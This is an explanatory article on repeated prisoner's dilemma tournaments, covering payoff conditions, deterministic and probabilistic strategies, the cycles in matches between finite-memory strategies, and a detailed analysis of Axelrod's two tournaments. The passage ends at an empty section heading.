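# Prisoner's dilemma tournaments: from deterministic strategies to probabilistic responses

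## The repeated game, its strategies and the round-robin tournament

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners who must decide whether to confess.

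The players in a prisoner's dilemma tournament are strategies, which are fixed rules for playing the repeated game, usually written as computer programs. They play each other in pairs and are ranked by total score. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the format famous with two tournaments around 1980. Some strategies are deterministic and always make the same move after the same history, while others choose some of their moves at random. Two deterministic strategies play the same match every time they meet. If either strategy chooses moves at random, the match is a random process, and its scores have an average and a spread.

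### A single round

Each player's payoff in a round depends on both choices. The usual numbers, which Axelrod also used, are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **You defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff. Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore dominates for both players, but if both defect, they get 1 each when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

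A repeated prisoner's dilemma must meet two conditions. The first, T > R > P > S, makes defection the dominant choice in a single round. The second, 2R > T + S, matters only when the game repeats. It ensures that two players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With the usual payoffs, turn-taking averages 2.5 points per player per round and cooperation gives 3. If T rises from 5 to 7, the ordering still holds, but turn-taking averages 3.5, which is more than cooperation gives. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, studies games that meet the second condition and games that don't, and notes that the literature often avoids this complication by keeping to games where cooperation is best.

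### What repetition changes, and how a match ends

In a repeated game, a player has something to lose by defecting, because a defection in one round can lead to defections in later rounds, while cooperation can lead to more cooperation. How much this matters depends on how the match ends.

Suppose both players know the game will last exactly 200 rounds. Nothing follows round 200, so both should defect there. Round 199 then cannot influence round 200, so both should defect in round 199 too, and so on back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, requires each player to be rational and to keep believing that the other is rational, even after moves that suggest otherwise. Real players in a long match of known length do not behave this way until the last few rounds. In a tournament, people write the strategies beforehand, so knowing the length mostly tempts them to add a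 defection or two at the end.

When a match has a fixed chance of stopping after each round, players don't know in advance which round will be the last, so they can't use backward induction. Axelrod's second tournament set that chance at 0.00346, so the probability w of continuing was 0.99654 and a match had an even chance of running past 200 rounds. A player's expected score is the payoff of the first round, plus w times the payoff of the second, plus w² times the payoff of the third, and so on. A player who earns one point every round has an expected total of 1/(1 − w).

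Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, uses this sum to show how the prospect of future rounds affects a player's choice now. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Always cooperating against it earns 3/(1 − w). Always defecting earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, earns 5/(1 − w²). At w = 0.9 the three totals are 30, 14 and about 26.3, so steady cooperation earns the most. Steady defection beats it only when w is below 1/2, and alternation only when w is below 2/3. With the usual payoffs, then, a player who faces tit for tat has a reason to cooperate throughout once the chance of another round reaches 2/3.

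The third way out is to make the match infinite. The total payoff is then infinite too, so theorists score the match by the average payoff per round in the long run. This is a convenient idealization, but it means that anything that happens only a finite number of times does not affect the score. For example, when tit for tat meets a strategy that always defects, it loses the first round 0 to 5 and then draws every round 1 to 1. Over 200 rounds it loses 199 to 204, but in the infinite match both sides average exactly 1.

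### Strategies, chance and mistakes

A strategy is a function from histories to moves, so it covers every situation that could arise, including those that never occur in a given match. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) defines it on all finite histories, including the empty one before the first round, and lets its value be a probability distribution over the two moves. The number of possible strategies grows rapidly with the number of rounds. A three-round match has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories at which a player must choose, so there are 2²¹, or 2,097,152, deterministic strategies for it.

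A strategy is deterministic if it cooperates with probability 0 or 1 after every history, and probabilistic if that probability is strictly between 0 and 1 after at least one history. An execution error is not part of the strategy. It occurs when a player accidentally makes the opposite of the move the strategy prescribes, and the error rate is the probability that this happens.

Deliberate randomness and error can be impossible to tell apart in the record of a match. Two players might behave identically except when the opponent has just cooperated. One then draws a random number and cooperates with probability 0.95, while the other always means to cooperate but defects by mistake 5% of the time. Either way, the opponent meets cooperation with probability 0.95, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Any given sequence of moves is therefore as likely with one player as with the other, so their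 scores have the same average and the same spread. Nowak and Sigmund (1988) offer both interpretations of the number 0.95 in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and the mathematics is the same under both.

Slips normally happen in both directions, though. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, give the resulting probability of cooperation as (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rule prescribes and ε is the error rate. Tit for tat with a 5% error rate therefore cooperates 95% of the time after cooperation and 5% of the time after defection. A deterministic rule with errors can only produce the probabilities ε and 1 − ε. Any such rule can be written as a probabilistic rule, but some probabilistic rules can't be written as a deterministic rule with errors. One example is a rule that always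 returns cooperation and forgives a quarter of all defections.

It also assumes that players treat their own mistakes like any other move. The economist Robert Sugden, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, considered players who know when they have defected by mistake and make up for it afterwards by cooperating more. Such a player's choices depend on whether a defection was a mistake, which the history of moves does not record.

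### The named strategies

Most named strategies depend only on the previous round. A memory-one strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. The conventional order is CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the opponent defected. For the opponent, the same round is DC.

| Strategy | First move | After CC, CD, DC, DD |
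|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Always defect | D | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit for tat | C | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Generous tit for tat | C | (1, q, 1, q), with q between 0 and 1 |
| Grim | C | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Random | C or D, evenly | (½, ½, ½, ½) |

Generous tit for tat plays tit for tat, except that it cooperates with probability q after the opponent defects. Grim cooperates until either player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after the good payoffs, T and R, and changes it after the bad ones, P and S. The last entry of its vector in the table is 1 because a player who has received P after DD switches from defecting to cooperating. Grim's vector differs only in that entry.

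A strategy includes an opening move as well as a vector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* lists a suspicious tit for tat, which has the same vector as ordinary tit for tat, (1, 0, 1, 0), but defects in round one. Two ordinary tit-for-tat players always cooperate and earn 3 a round each, while a suspicious player and an ordinary one take turns defecting and average 2.5 each. When all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the long-run average does not depend on the opening move. This is one reason why *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) keeps every probability at least a small distance from 0 and 1, which also amounts to assuming a small rate of error.

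A reactive strategy is simpler still, since it depends only on the opponent's last move. It cooperates with probability p after the opponent cooperated and q after the opponent defected. Its entries for CC and DC are therefore equal, as are those for CD and DD, so the reactive strategy (p, q) is the memory-one strategy (p, q, p, q). Tit for tat is (1, 0). Grim and win-stay, lose-shift are not reactive, since both cooperate after CC and defect after DC, even though the opponent cooperated in both cases.

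The reactive strategies form a square with coordinates p and q, and the memory-one strategies form a four-dimensional cube that contains this square as a flat slice. The corners are the deterministic strategies, and every other point is a probabilistic strategy. The cube has sixteen corners and the square has four: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and (0, 1), which does the opposite of the opponent's last move. Generous tit for tat lies on the edge of the square between tit for tat and always cooperate, and random is at the centre. Strategies with longer memories need cubes with more dimensions. Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it needs two rounds of memory. A memory-two strategy has sixteen probabilities, so its cube has 65,536 corners.

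### From pairwise scores to a ranking

In a round robin, every strategy plays every other and usually a copy of itself. A strategy's result is the sum or average of its scores across these matches. The table shows a round robin between tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift and always defect, with 200 rounds per match and no errors. Each row gives a strategy's points against each opponent, then its total. The last two columns show the results when always cooperate joins the field.

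| | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Always defect | Total, three entrants | Always cooperate | Total, four entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 600 | 600 | 199 | **1,399** | 600 | 1,999 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 600 | 600 | 100 | 1,300 | 600 | 1,900 |
| Always defect | 204 | 600 | 200 | 1,004 | 1,000 | **2,004** |
| Always cooperate | 600 | 600 | 0 | – | 600 | 1,800 |

With three entrants, always defect outscores both of its opponents in their individual matches but finishes last on total points. Tit for tat finishes first without outscoring any opponent, because it scores 600 with each partner that cooperates, while always defect earns only 200 against its own copy. Without the matches between copies, always defect leads by 804 to 799. The ranking depends just as much on the entry list. Adding one strategy that anyone can exploit moves always defect from last place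 to first.

Tit for tat could not have outscored any opponent here, or in any other error-free match. The gap between the scores changes only when one player defects alone, which gains that player 5 points on the other. The final gap is therefore 5 times the difference between the two players' numbers of defections. Tit for tat copies each of its opponent's defections one round later, so the two counts can differ only if the opponent defects in the last round, when there is no time for a reply. Tit for tat therefore either ties or loses by exactly 5 points, however long the match. The deficit per round approaches zero as the match gets longer, and Dimou and McAvoy prove that tit for tat can force equal payoffs on both players only when the match is infinite.

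The scores from Axelrod's first tournament fit this. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the table, in which each score is an average over five matches, and tit for tat never trails an opponent by more than 5 points. It came first on points, averaging 504 a match, but last on matches won, with none. The program that won the most matches, twelve, came eleventh on points. Across all fifteen entrants, the two rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and occasional random errors, the correlation was −0.45.

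Always defect can never finish a match behind, because nobody can defect alone against it. A tournament that counted wins would therefore reward defection, the move that the repeated game gives players a reason to avoid. This weakens the argument by Rapoport and colleagues that total points are an odd criterion because football leagues do not rank teams by goals scored. Their broader complaint is stronger, because a strategy's total does depend on who else entered, and a few weak programs can decide the order at the top.

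## How a match between two deterministic strategies is worked out

A match between two deterministic strategies with limited memory is easy to calculate, however long it is, because play always settles into a cycle. The strategies can tell apart only a finite number of situations, so sooner or later one comes up a second time. Both players then move as they did before, and the cycle begins again.

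### Why play must repeat

The argument is simplest for two memory-one strategies. Each player's next move depends only on the outcome of the last round, so each of the four outcomes leads to exactly one next outcome. For example, when win-stay, lose-shift plays always defect, the match opens with CD (the move of win-stay, lose-shift is written first). Win-stay, lose-shift earns 0 and switches to defection, so the next outcome is DD. It then earns 1 and switches back to cooperation, so the outcome returns to CD. The match alternates between these two outcomes until it ends.

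There are only four possible outcomes, so one must repeat by the fifth round. A match may begin with rounds whose outcomes never recur, called the lead-in. The lead-in and one pass through the cycle together take at most four rounds. Tit for tat reaches this limit against the strategy (0, 1), which does the opposite of the opponent's last move. If both open with cooperation, the outcomes run CC, CD, DD, DC and then return to CC, and each player averages 2.25 points per round.

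Longer memories raise the limit but do not remove it. Two strategies that remember two rounds respond to one of sixteen possible pairs of outcomes, so their lead-in and cycle together take at most sixteen rounds. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the general argument by treating each strategy as a machine with a finite number of internal states. Each state has a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Always cooperate needs one state, and tit for tat and grim need two each. A strategy that answers a defection with three defections and then returns to cooperation needs four.

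When a machine with m states plays a machine with n states, there are mn possible pairs of states. Each pair determines the next, so the lead-in and one full cycle together last at most mn rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two-state machines are exactly the deterministic memory-one strategies, so the limit for them is again 2 × 2 = 4 rounds.

Actual cycles are often shorter than the bound. *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mathieu and Delahaye, 2017) includes a program that plays D, D, C repeatedly, which takes three states. Against Rubinstein's four-state punisher the bound is twelve rounds, but both return to their starting states after nine. Each scores 17 points per cycle, or about 1.89 a round.

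The argument fails for a strategy that keeps an unlimited count. Mathieu and Delahaye describe one such strategy, gradual, which defects once after the opponent's first defection, twice after the second, and so on, with two cooperative moves after each punishment. Against always defect, its punishments keep getting longer, so the match never settles into a cycle. Its average still approaches 1 point a round because the cooperative moves become rarer.

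### The exact score

Let k be the number of rounds in the lead-in, A the points a player earns in those rounds, and c the player's average over one cycle. After n rounds the player has

A + (n − k) × c

points, provided the match stops at the end of a cycle. If it stops partway through, one counts the complete cycles and then adds the leftover rounds one at a time.

When tit for tat plays always defect for 200 rounds, the match has a lead-in of one round, CD, and then a one-round cycle, DD. Tit for tat scores 0 + 199 × 1 = 199, and always defect scores 5 + 199 × 1 = 204. Win-stay, lose-shift against always defect has no lead-in and a two-round cycle, CD and then DD. Win-stay, lose-shift scores 0 and then 1, an average of 0.5 per round, and always defect scores 5 and then 1, an average of 3. Their totals after 200 rounds are 100 and 600. A 201st round ends the match mid-cycle, with totals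 of 100 and 605.

Leftover rounds like this one can affect who wins a tournament. Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran tournaments with a program that uses no random numbers and recorded the winners after each added round. Kretz found the winners by repeatedly removing every strategy that scored below average. In one case the entrants were the eight deterministic strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, the payoffs were 5, 4, 2 and 0, and no strategy played against a copy of itself. From round 162 on, the list of winners alternated between two versions, one for odd numbers of rounds and one for even.

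In an infinite match, the lead-in does not affect the payoff, which is c. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) studies a machine that defects for the first N rounds and then cooperates, as long as its opponent does the same. Over 200 rounds, two copies with N = 3 score 3 × 1 + 197 × 3 = 594 points each, 6 fewer than two players who cooperate throughout. Over an infinite match, both pairs average 3 points per round.

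If the match continues after each round with probability w, the order of payoffs within the cycle matters too, because earlier rounds are more likely to take place. Against always defect, win-stay, lose-shift gets 0 and then 1 in each cycle, so its expected total is w/(1 − w²). At w = 0.9 that is about 4.74 points over an expected ten rounds, slightly less than the 5 points it would get at its long-run average of 0.5 a round.

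### Five strategies without errors

The table gives each row strategy's long-run average score per round against each column strategy. The last two columns show its average over all five matches, including the one against a copy of itself, and its total when every match lasts 200 rounds.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | Grim | Win-stay, lose-shift | Average | Total, 200 rounds |
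|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **2.6** | 2,599 |
| Grim | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **2.6** | 2,599 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 2,400 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 2,208 |

Always defect comes last even though it never trails in a match. It does well against always cooperate and scores 3 against win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates every other round. Against tit for tat, grim and a copy of itself, it scores only 1.

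The ranking changes if strategies do not play their own copies. Always defect then averages 2.5 and ties with tit for tat and grim. Over 200 rounds, however, it wins by 2,008 points to 1,999, entirely because of the lead-ins. Always defect gains 4 extra points in the first round against each of tit for tat and grim, while they each lose 1 point in that round. The lead is 9 points after any even number of rounds, so longer matches do not remove it. Kretz found that the winner also depended on self-play among the eight strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, tit for tat won the elimination tournament when strategies played their own copies, and always defect won when they did not.

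Since no chance is involved, anyone who runs these matches must get the same numbers. Mathieu and Delahaye recommend checking any simulation program against a tournament of seventeen deterministic strategies, and the small table above can be used in the same way. The table's results hold only if players make no mistakes. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* shows that once errors are possible, however rare, two grim players almost never cooperate and two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time.

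### Why nice strategies look alike

Four of the five strategies in the table are nice, meaning they are never the first to defect. When two nice strategies meet, both cooperate in every round, so their rules for answering a defection never come into play. This is why the sixteen averages that these four earn against each other and their own copies are all 3. It is also why tit for tat cannot distinguish any two nice strategies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

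The nice strategies in a round robin therefore all earn the same from each other, and only the other entrants can separate them. Here the only other entrant is always defect, so the 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 that the four nice strategies earn against it determine their ranking. Tit for tat would forgive an opponent that returned to cooperation and grim would not, but always defect never returns to cooperation, so the two tie.

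Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, point out that always cooperate does just as well as tit for tat in a population of tit-for-tat players, and that suspicious tit for tat, which opens with defection, does just as well as always defect in a population of players who always defect. In the second case, both players defect in every round, so neither finds out how the other would respond to cooperation.

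A player can tell nice strategies apart only by defecting. Defecting in the first two rounds and cooperating in the third is enough to separate the four in the table. In rounds two to four, always cooperate plays C, C, C; tit for tat plays D, D, C; win-stay, lose-shift plays D, C, C; and grim plays D, D, D. If the opponent is grim, this test permanently ends its cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is why the designer of Adaptive Pavlov, a successful later program, had it play tit for tat for six rounds to identify its opponents instead. That kept cooperation with grim possible, but prevented the program from recognising and exploiting an unconditional cooperator.

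The unused rules also matter if players prefer simpler strategies. When two grim players meet, neither ever enters its punishing state, so either could switch to always cooperate and earn just as much with a simpler machine. Rubinstein assumes that players care first about their average payoff and then about having as few states as possible. He also requires that no player would want to change machines at any point in the match. Under these conditions, mutual cooperation cannot be the lasting outcome, because players would drop their unused punishments and defecting would then earn more than cooperating.

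Muhammad and Joseph deduct a fixed number of points per round for each state in a player's machine, and show how a lead-in can avoid the problem if players choose their machines only once, at the start. Two copies of their machine use the defecting states in the first N rounds, so a player who dropped one could no longer complete the opening sequence and reach cooperation. With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation survives this way as long as the deduction is no more than a third of a point per state per round, and the best opening has two or three defections. An opening with only one defection fails at any positive deduction, because the machine is then win-stay, lose-shift with a defecting first move, and always defect earns 3 a round against it, the same as mutual cooperation, with one state fewer.

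### When the opening move matters for ever

In an infinite match, the payoff of the first round does not affect the average, but the first move can decide which cycle the players end up in. When two copies of tit for tat play each other, CC leads to CC, DD leads to DD, and CD and DC lead to each other, so the players stay in whichever of these three cycles they start in. They average 3 each if both open with cooperation, 1 if both open with defection, and 2.5 if they open differently.

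Other strategies react differently to the same mismatch. The next table shows what happens when two players use the same memory-one vector but the second player starts by defecting.

| Both players use | Outcomes from round one | Long-run average for each |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | CD, DC, CD, DC, … | 2.5 |
| Grim | CD, DD, DD, DD, … | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CD, DD, CC, CC, … | 3 |

Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to CC within two rounds of any other outcome, so their opening moves affect only the first few rounds. Recovery depends on the opponent, though. If win-stay, lose-shift opens with cooperation against suspicious tit for tat, the outcomes repeat in the cycle CD, DC, DD. Each player earns 0, 5 and 1 in some order over the cycle, for an average of 2. Against ordinary tit for tat, both would average 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions this three-round cycle as a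 weakness of win-stay, lose-shift.

No first move is best against every opponent. Mathieu and Delahaye observe that a player must defect at once to score the most against always defect, but must cooperate at once to score the most against grim. Over 200 rounds, a player who opens with cooperation against always defect and then defects every round scores only one point less than the maximum. But a player who opens with defection against grim can score at most 204 points, compared with 600 for steady cooperation.

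## Axelrod's two tournaments and the lessons drawn from them

In 1979 Axelrod invited other people to submit strategies for a round-robin tournament. He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, most of whom had published on game theory or the prisoner's dilemma. He added the random strategy as a fifteenth program.

### The first tournament

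Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs, for a total of 120 pairings. Axelrod ran the round robin five times, for 120,000 rounds in all. The scores below are averages per match.

Most entrants had seen the results of a preliminary tournament, in which tit for tat came second, and knew that a random strategy would be included. According to Axelrod, many of their programs were attempts to improve on tit for tat, but none of them beat it. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, submitted tit for tat itself, which was four statements long and won with an average of 504 points. The longest program had 77 statements and came fourteenth.

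Eight of the programs were nice, if the definition includes two that defected only in the last two rounds. They took the first eight places, averaging 472 to 504 points. The best of the other seven, by James Graaskamp, averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points in each match against one another, and each played eight such matches out of fifteen, including one against its own copy.

### Programs that used chance

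Several of the fifteen programs drew random numbers. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the entries, five of which have rules short enough for a table. Except for Random, each of the five is named after its author.

| Program | Place | Average | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grofman | 4 | 482 | Cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and otherwise cooperates with probability 2/7 |
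| Feld | 11 | 328 | Plays tit for tat, but its probability of returning cooperation falls from 1 to ½ over the match |
| Joss | 12 | 304 | Plays tit for tat, but defects 10% of the time after the opponent cooperates |
| Tullock | 13 | 301 | Cooperates for eleven rounds, then cooperates 10% less often than the opponent did in the previous ten |
| Random | 15 | 276 | Cooperates with probability ½ |

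Joss is the reactive strategy (0.9, 0), and Grofman has the memory-one vector (1, 2/7, 2/7, 1).

Four of these five came eleventh or lower, but randomness alone does not explain their low ranks. Feld, Joss and Tullock used chance to defect against opponents that were cooperating. Grofman, which came fourth, drew a random number only after a round in which the two players had made different moves, so it was never the first to defect.

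A few unprovoked defections could greatly lower both players' scores. Joss averaged 230 points against tit for tat, and tit for tat averaged 225, because each of Joss's random defections set off a series of retaliations. Two copies of tit for tat earned 600 each.

Axelrod ran the tournament five times to get steadier averages for the matches that involved chance, but some noise remained. When tit for tat plays random, all four outcomes are equally likely from the second round on, so its expected score is about 449 points, but its five matches averaged 441. Tit for tat gained nothing by reciprocating in these matches, because random's next move does not depend on what its opponent does. Grim, James Friedman's entry, stopped cooperating after random's first defection and averaged 598.

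### The two kingmakers

As in the small round robins above, the order of the nice programs depended on their matches with the others. Axelrod found that two of the seven programs that were not nice, Graaskamp's and Leslie Downing's, largely determined this order, and he called them kingmakers.

Downing's program estimated how often the opponent cooperated after the program had cooperated and how often the opponent cooperated after the program had defected. It updated both estimates after every round and chose the moves that would score the most in the long run if the estimates were correct. If the estimates were close together, the opponent did not seem to react to the program's moves, so defecting would score best. If the opponent cooperated mainly in return for cooperation, cooperating would score best. Both estimates started at ½, as if the opponent did not react, so the program opened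 every match with two defections. Only tit for tat and the program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi responded in a way that led it to cooperate.

Graaskamp's program played tit for tat for 50 rounds, defected once, and then played tit for tat for another five rounds. If the opponent's replies matched those of tit for tat, the program went on cooperating. Against most other opponents, it defected again at random intervals of 5 to 15 rounds.

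The table shows what the eight nice programs scored against the kingmakers. The last column gives the average each would have had if neither kingmaker had entered.

| Program | Average | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing | Average without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | **504** | 597 | 597 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 | **515** |
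| Grofman | 482 | 376 | 309 | 504 |
| Shubik | 481 | 348 | 271 | 507 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 319 | 200 | 511 |
| Friedman (grim) | 473 | 307 | 207 | 507 |
| Davis | 472 | 307 | 194 | 506 |

Tit for tat needed both kingmakers, Graaskamp's and Downing's programs, to win. Without Graaskamp's, Tideman and Chieruzzi would have come first, with 514 points to tit for tat's 498. Without Downing's, Rudy Nydegger would have won with 509, and tit for tat would again have had 498. With both removed, tit for tat would have come last of the eight nice programs. Its ability to get back to cooperation with both kingmakers was a real strength, but its win depended on those two of its fifteen matches.

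### Three programs that would have won

Axelrod also tested programs that nobody had entered and found three that would have beaten tit for tat's 504 points. Tit for two tats averaged 532. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample of how to write a program, so anyone could have won by submitting it. Look Ahead, which used methods from chess programs and had won the preliminary tournament, averaged 520. The best was Downing's program with different starting estimates. If it had begun by assuming that opponents do react to its moves, it would have averaged 542 and come first instead of tenth.

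Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive. Many of their programs defected early without provocation, and nearly all were less forgiving than would have been best. Downing's program was also too pessimistic about how opponents would respond. These three results show how each program would have done against the original field, though, and a new tournament would have a different one.

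### The second tournament

Axelrod sent everyone who entered the second tournament the full analysis of the first, which included three programs that would have won the first tournament had they been entered. The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, and adding random brought the field to 63 programs. Most of the entrants were computer hobbyists, including one who was ten years old. The rules allowed people to enter a program that someone else had written, but only Anatol Rapoport entered tit for tat. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the results.

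Under the announced rules, each match had a fixed 0.00346 chance of ending after every round, which gives an expected length of 289 rounds. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths at random before the tournament and used the same five for every pair: 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds. The entrants did not know these lengths. The matches averaged 151 rounds, about half the expected length, so two players who always cooperated with each other scored an average of 453 points each per match.

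Tit for tat won again with 434.7 points, followed by Danny Champion's program with 433.9 and Otto Borufsen's with 431.8. Entrants averaged 2.60 points a round, compared with 2.10 in the first tournament. Nice programs again scored higher, making up fourteen of the top fifteen but only one of the bottom fifteen. Across the whole field, the correlation between niceness and score was 0.58.

This field was not purely deterministic either. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes Champion's program from the surviving code. It cooperated for ten rounds and played tit for tat for the next fifteen. After that it defected only if the opponent had just defected and had cooperated in fewer than 60% of rounds so far, and a random number exceeded that cooperation rate. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top fifteen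 that was not nice, defected in round 37 and then at random with increasing probability, until the opponent retaliated immediately.

The advice from the first tournament worked badly in the second. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, which came twenty-fourth. Two people entered the improved version of Downing's program, and both finished in the bottom half. Other entrants had read the same advice and expected forgiving opponents, so they wrote programs to exploit them.

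One of these was Tester, by David Gladstein. It defected in the first round. If the opponent ever defected, Tester cooperated once as an apology and then played tit for tat. Otherwise it cooperated in rounds two and three and then defected every other round. Tit for two tats never retaliated, because Tester never defected twice in a row, so it earned 3 and 0 points alternately, an average of 1.5 a round, or about 227 in a match. Tit for tat defected in round two, received the apology, and scored 452, one point less than steady cooperation would have earned.

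Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer was more patient. It usually cooperated for the first dozen or two dozen rounds before trying an unprovoked defection. If the opponent tolerated this, Tranquilizer defected more, but as long as it was averaging at least 2.25 points, it never defected twice in a row or in more than a quarter of all rounds. Neither program did well. Tranquilizer came twenty-seventh and Tester forty-sixth, because enough opponents retaliated that the exploiters lost more points than they gained.

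### Predicting the scores from five opponents

With 63 programs, the table of pairwise scores has 3,969 entries. To make sense of it, Axelrod looked for a few opponents whose results would predict a program's score against the whole field. A stepwise regression, which adds the most useful predictors one at a time, picked five. If S6 is a program's score against the sixth-placed entry, S30 its score against the thirtieth-placed entry, and so on, its predicted tournament score is

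120.0 + 0.202 S6 + 0.198 S30 + 0.110 S35 + 0.072 S46 + 0.086 S27

S46 is the score against Tester and S27 the score against Tranquilizer. The other three are scores against nice programs, one by Graaskamp and Ken Katzen, one by Jonathan Pinkley and one by Robert Adams. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.979, so scores against these five opponents account for 96% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.96). Knight and colleagues give 0.979 as the R², but their own fit to a rerun of the tournament produced an R² of 0.957, close to Axelrod's 0.96.

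The formula shows how niceness and retaliation each raised scores. Every nice program scored 453 against each of the three nice opponents, which together carry about three quarters of the total weight, while programs that were not nice usually scored lower against them. The predicted scores of nice programs differ only because of their results against Tester and Tranquilizer. Tit for two tats scored 225 points less than tit for tat against Tester and 56 less against Tranquilizer. After weighting, these differences account for about 21 points of the actual 27-point gap between the two programs.

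The formula is much less useful for explaining who came first. It predicts about 421 points for both tit for tat and the sixth-placed program. The top seven programs' actual scores were within ten points of each other, and the prediction errors are often about that large.

Axelrod then used the formula to test whether tit for tat would have won with a different mix of opponents. He recalculated the scores five times, each time making one of the five opponents five times as influential. In a sixth version, he gave the same extra weight to the part of each score that the formula leaves unexplained. Tit for tat won five of the six versions. Robert Leyland's entry, which had come forty-ninth in the actual tournament, won the version that gave extra weight to Pinkley's program. It had earned 90 points more than tit for tat against that program. Like Tranquilizer, it began by cooperating and then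 tested what it could get away with.

Tit for tat's five wins out of six are weaker evidence than they seem. All nice programs scored 453 against Graaskamp and Katzen's program and against Adams's, so giving either one extra weight added the same amount to every nice program's score. Tit for tat was therefore certain to stay ahead of the other nice programs in those two versions. In the version that magnified the unexplained part, it beat Champion's program by less than a point.

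### Why Axelrod thought tit for tat won

Axelrod credited the success of tit for tat to four properties. It is nice, so it avoids unnecessary trouble. It is retaliatory, so opponents gain little by defecting again. It is forgiving, so cooperation can resume. It is clear, so opponents can work out that cooperating with it is their best option. As further evidence, he cited a simulation in which higher-scoring programs became more common with each generation and tit for tat kept its lead.

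The evidence for niceness is the strongest, but its advantage depended on which other programs were entered. If only matches against the seven programs that were not nice had counted in the first tournament, Downing's program would have led with an average of 438 points, followed by Graaskamp's with 430 and tit for tat with 397. The nice programs won because they could cooperate with each other, and there were eight of them in the first tournament and 39 in the second.

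Programs had to balance retaliation against forgiveness, and the best balance differed between the two tournaments. A program more forgiving than tit for tat would have won the first but did poorly in the second. Too little forgiveness also lowered scores. Axelrod writes that grim, the least forgiving of the nice programs, scored lowest among them in the first tournament, but his table puts grim seventh and Morton Davis's program eighth, a point or two behind. This discrepancy barely affects the argument, since Davis's program cooperated for the first ten rounds whatever happened and then played grim.

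The value of clarity is harder to test because clarity can help only against opponents that adjust to what they observe, as Downing's program did. The Tideman and Chieruzzi program had 41 statements, compared with four for tit for tat, but did just as well against Downing's program. Program length did not predict scores in either tournament. Axelrod also acknowledged that tit for tat may have benefited from its reputation, since entrants expected to meet it and designed their programs to get along with it. Knight and colleagues make the same point about the second tournament, where programs cooperated in 75% of rounds on average. When opponents already cooperate with tit for tat, a more sophisticated strategy has little to gain.

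### Changing the format and the payoffs

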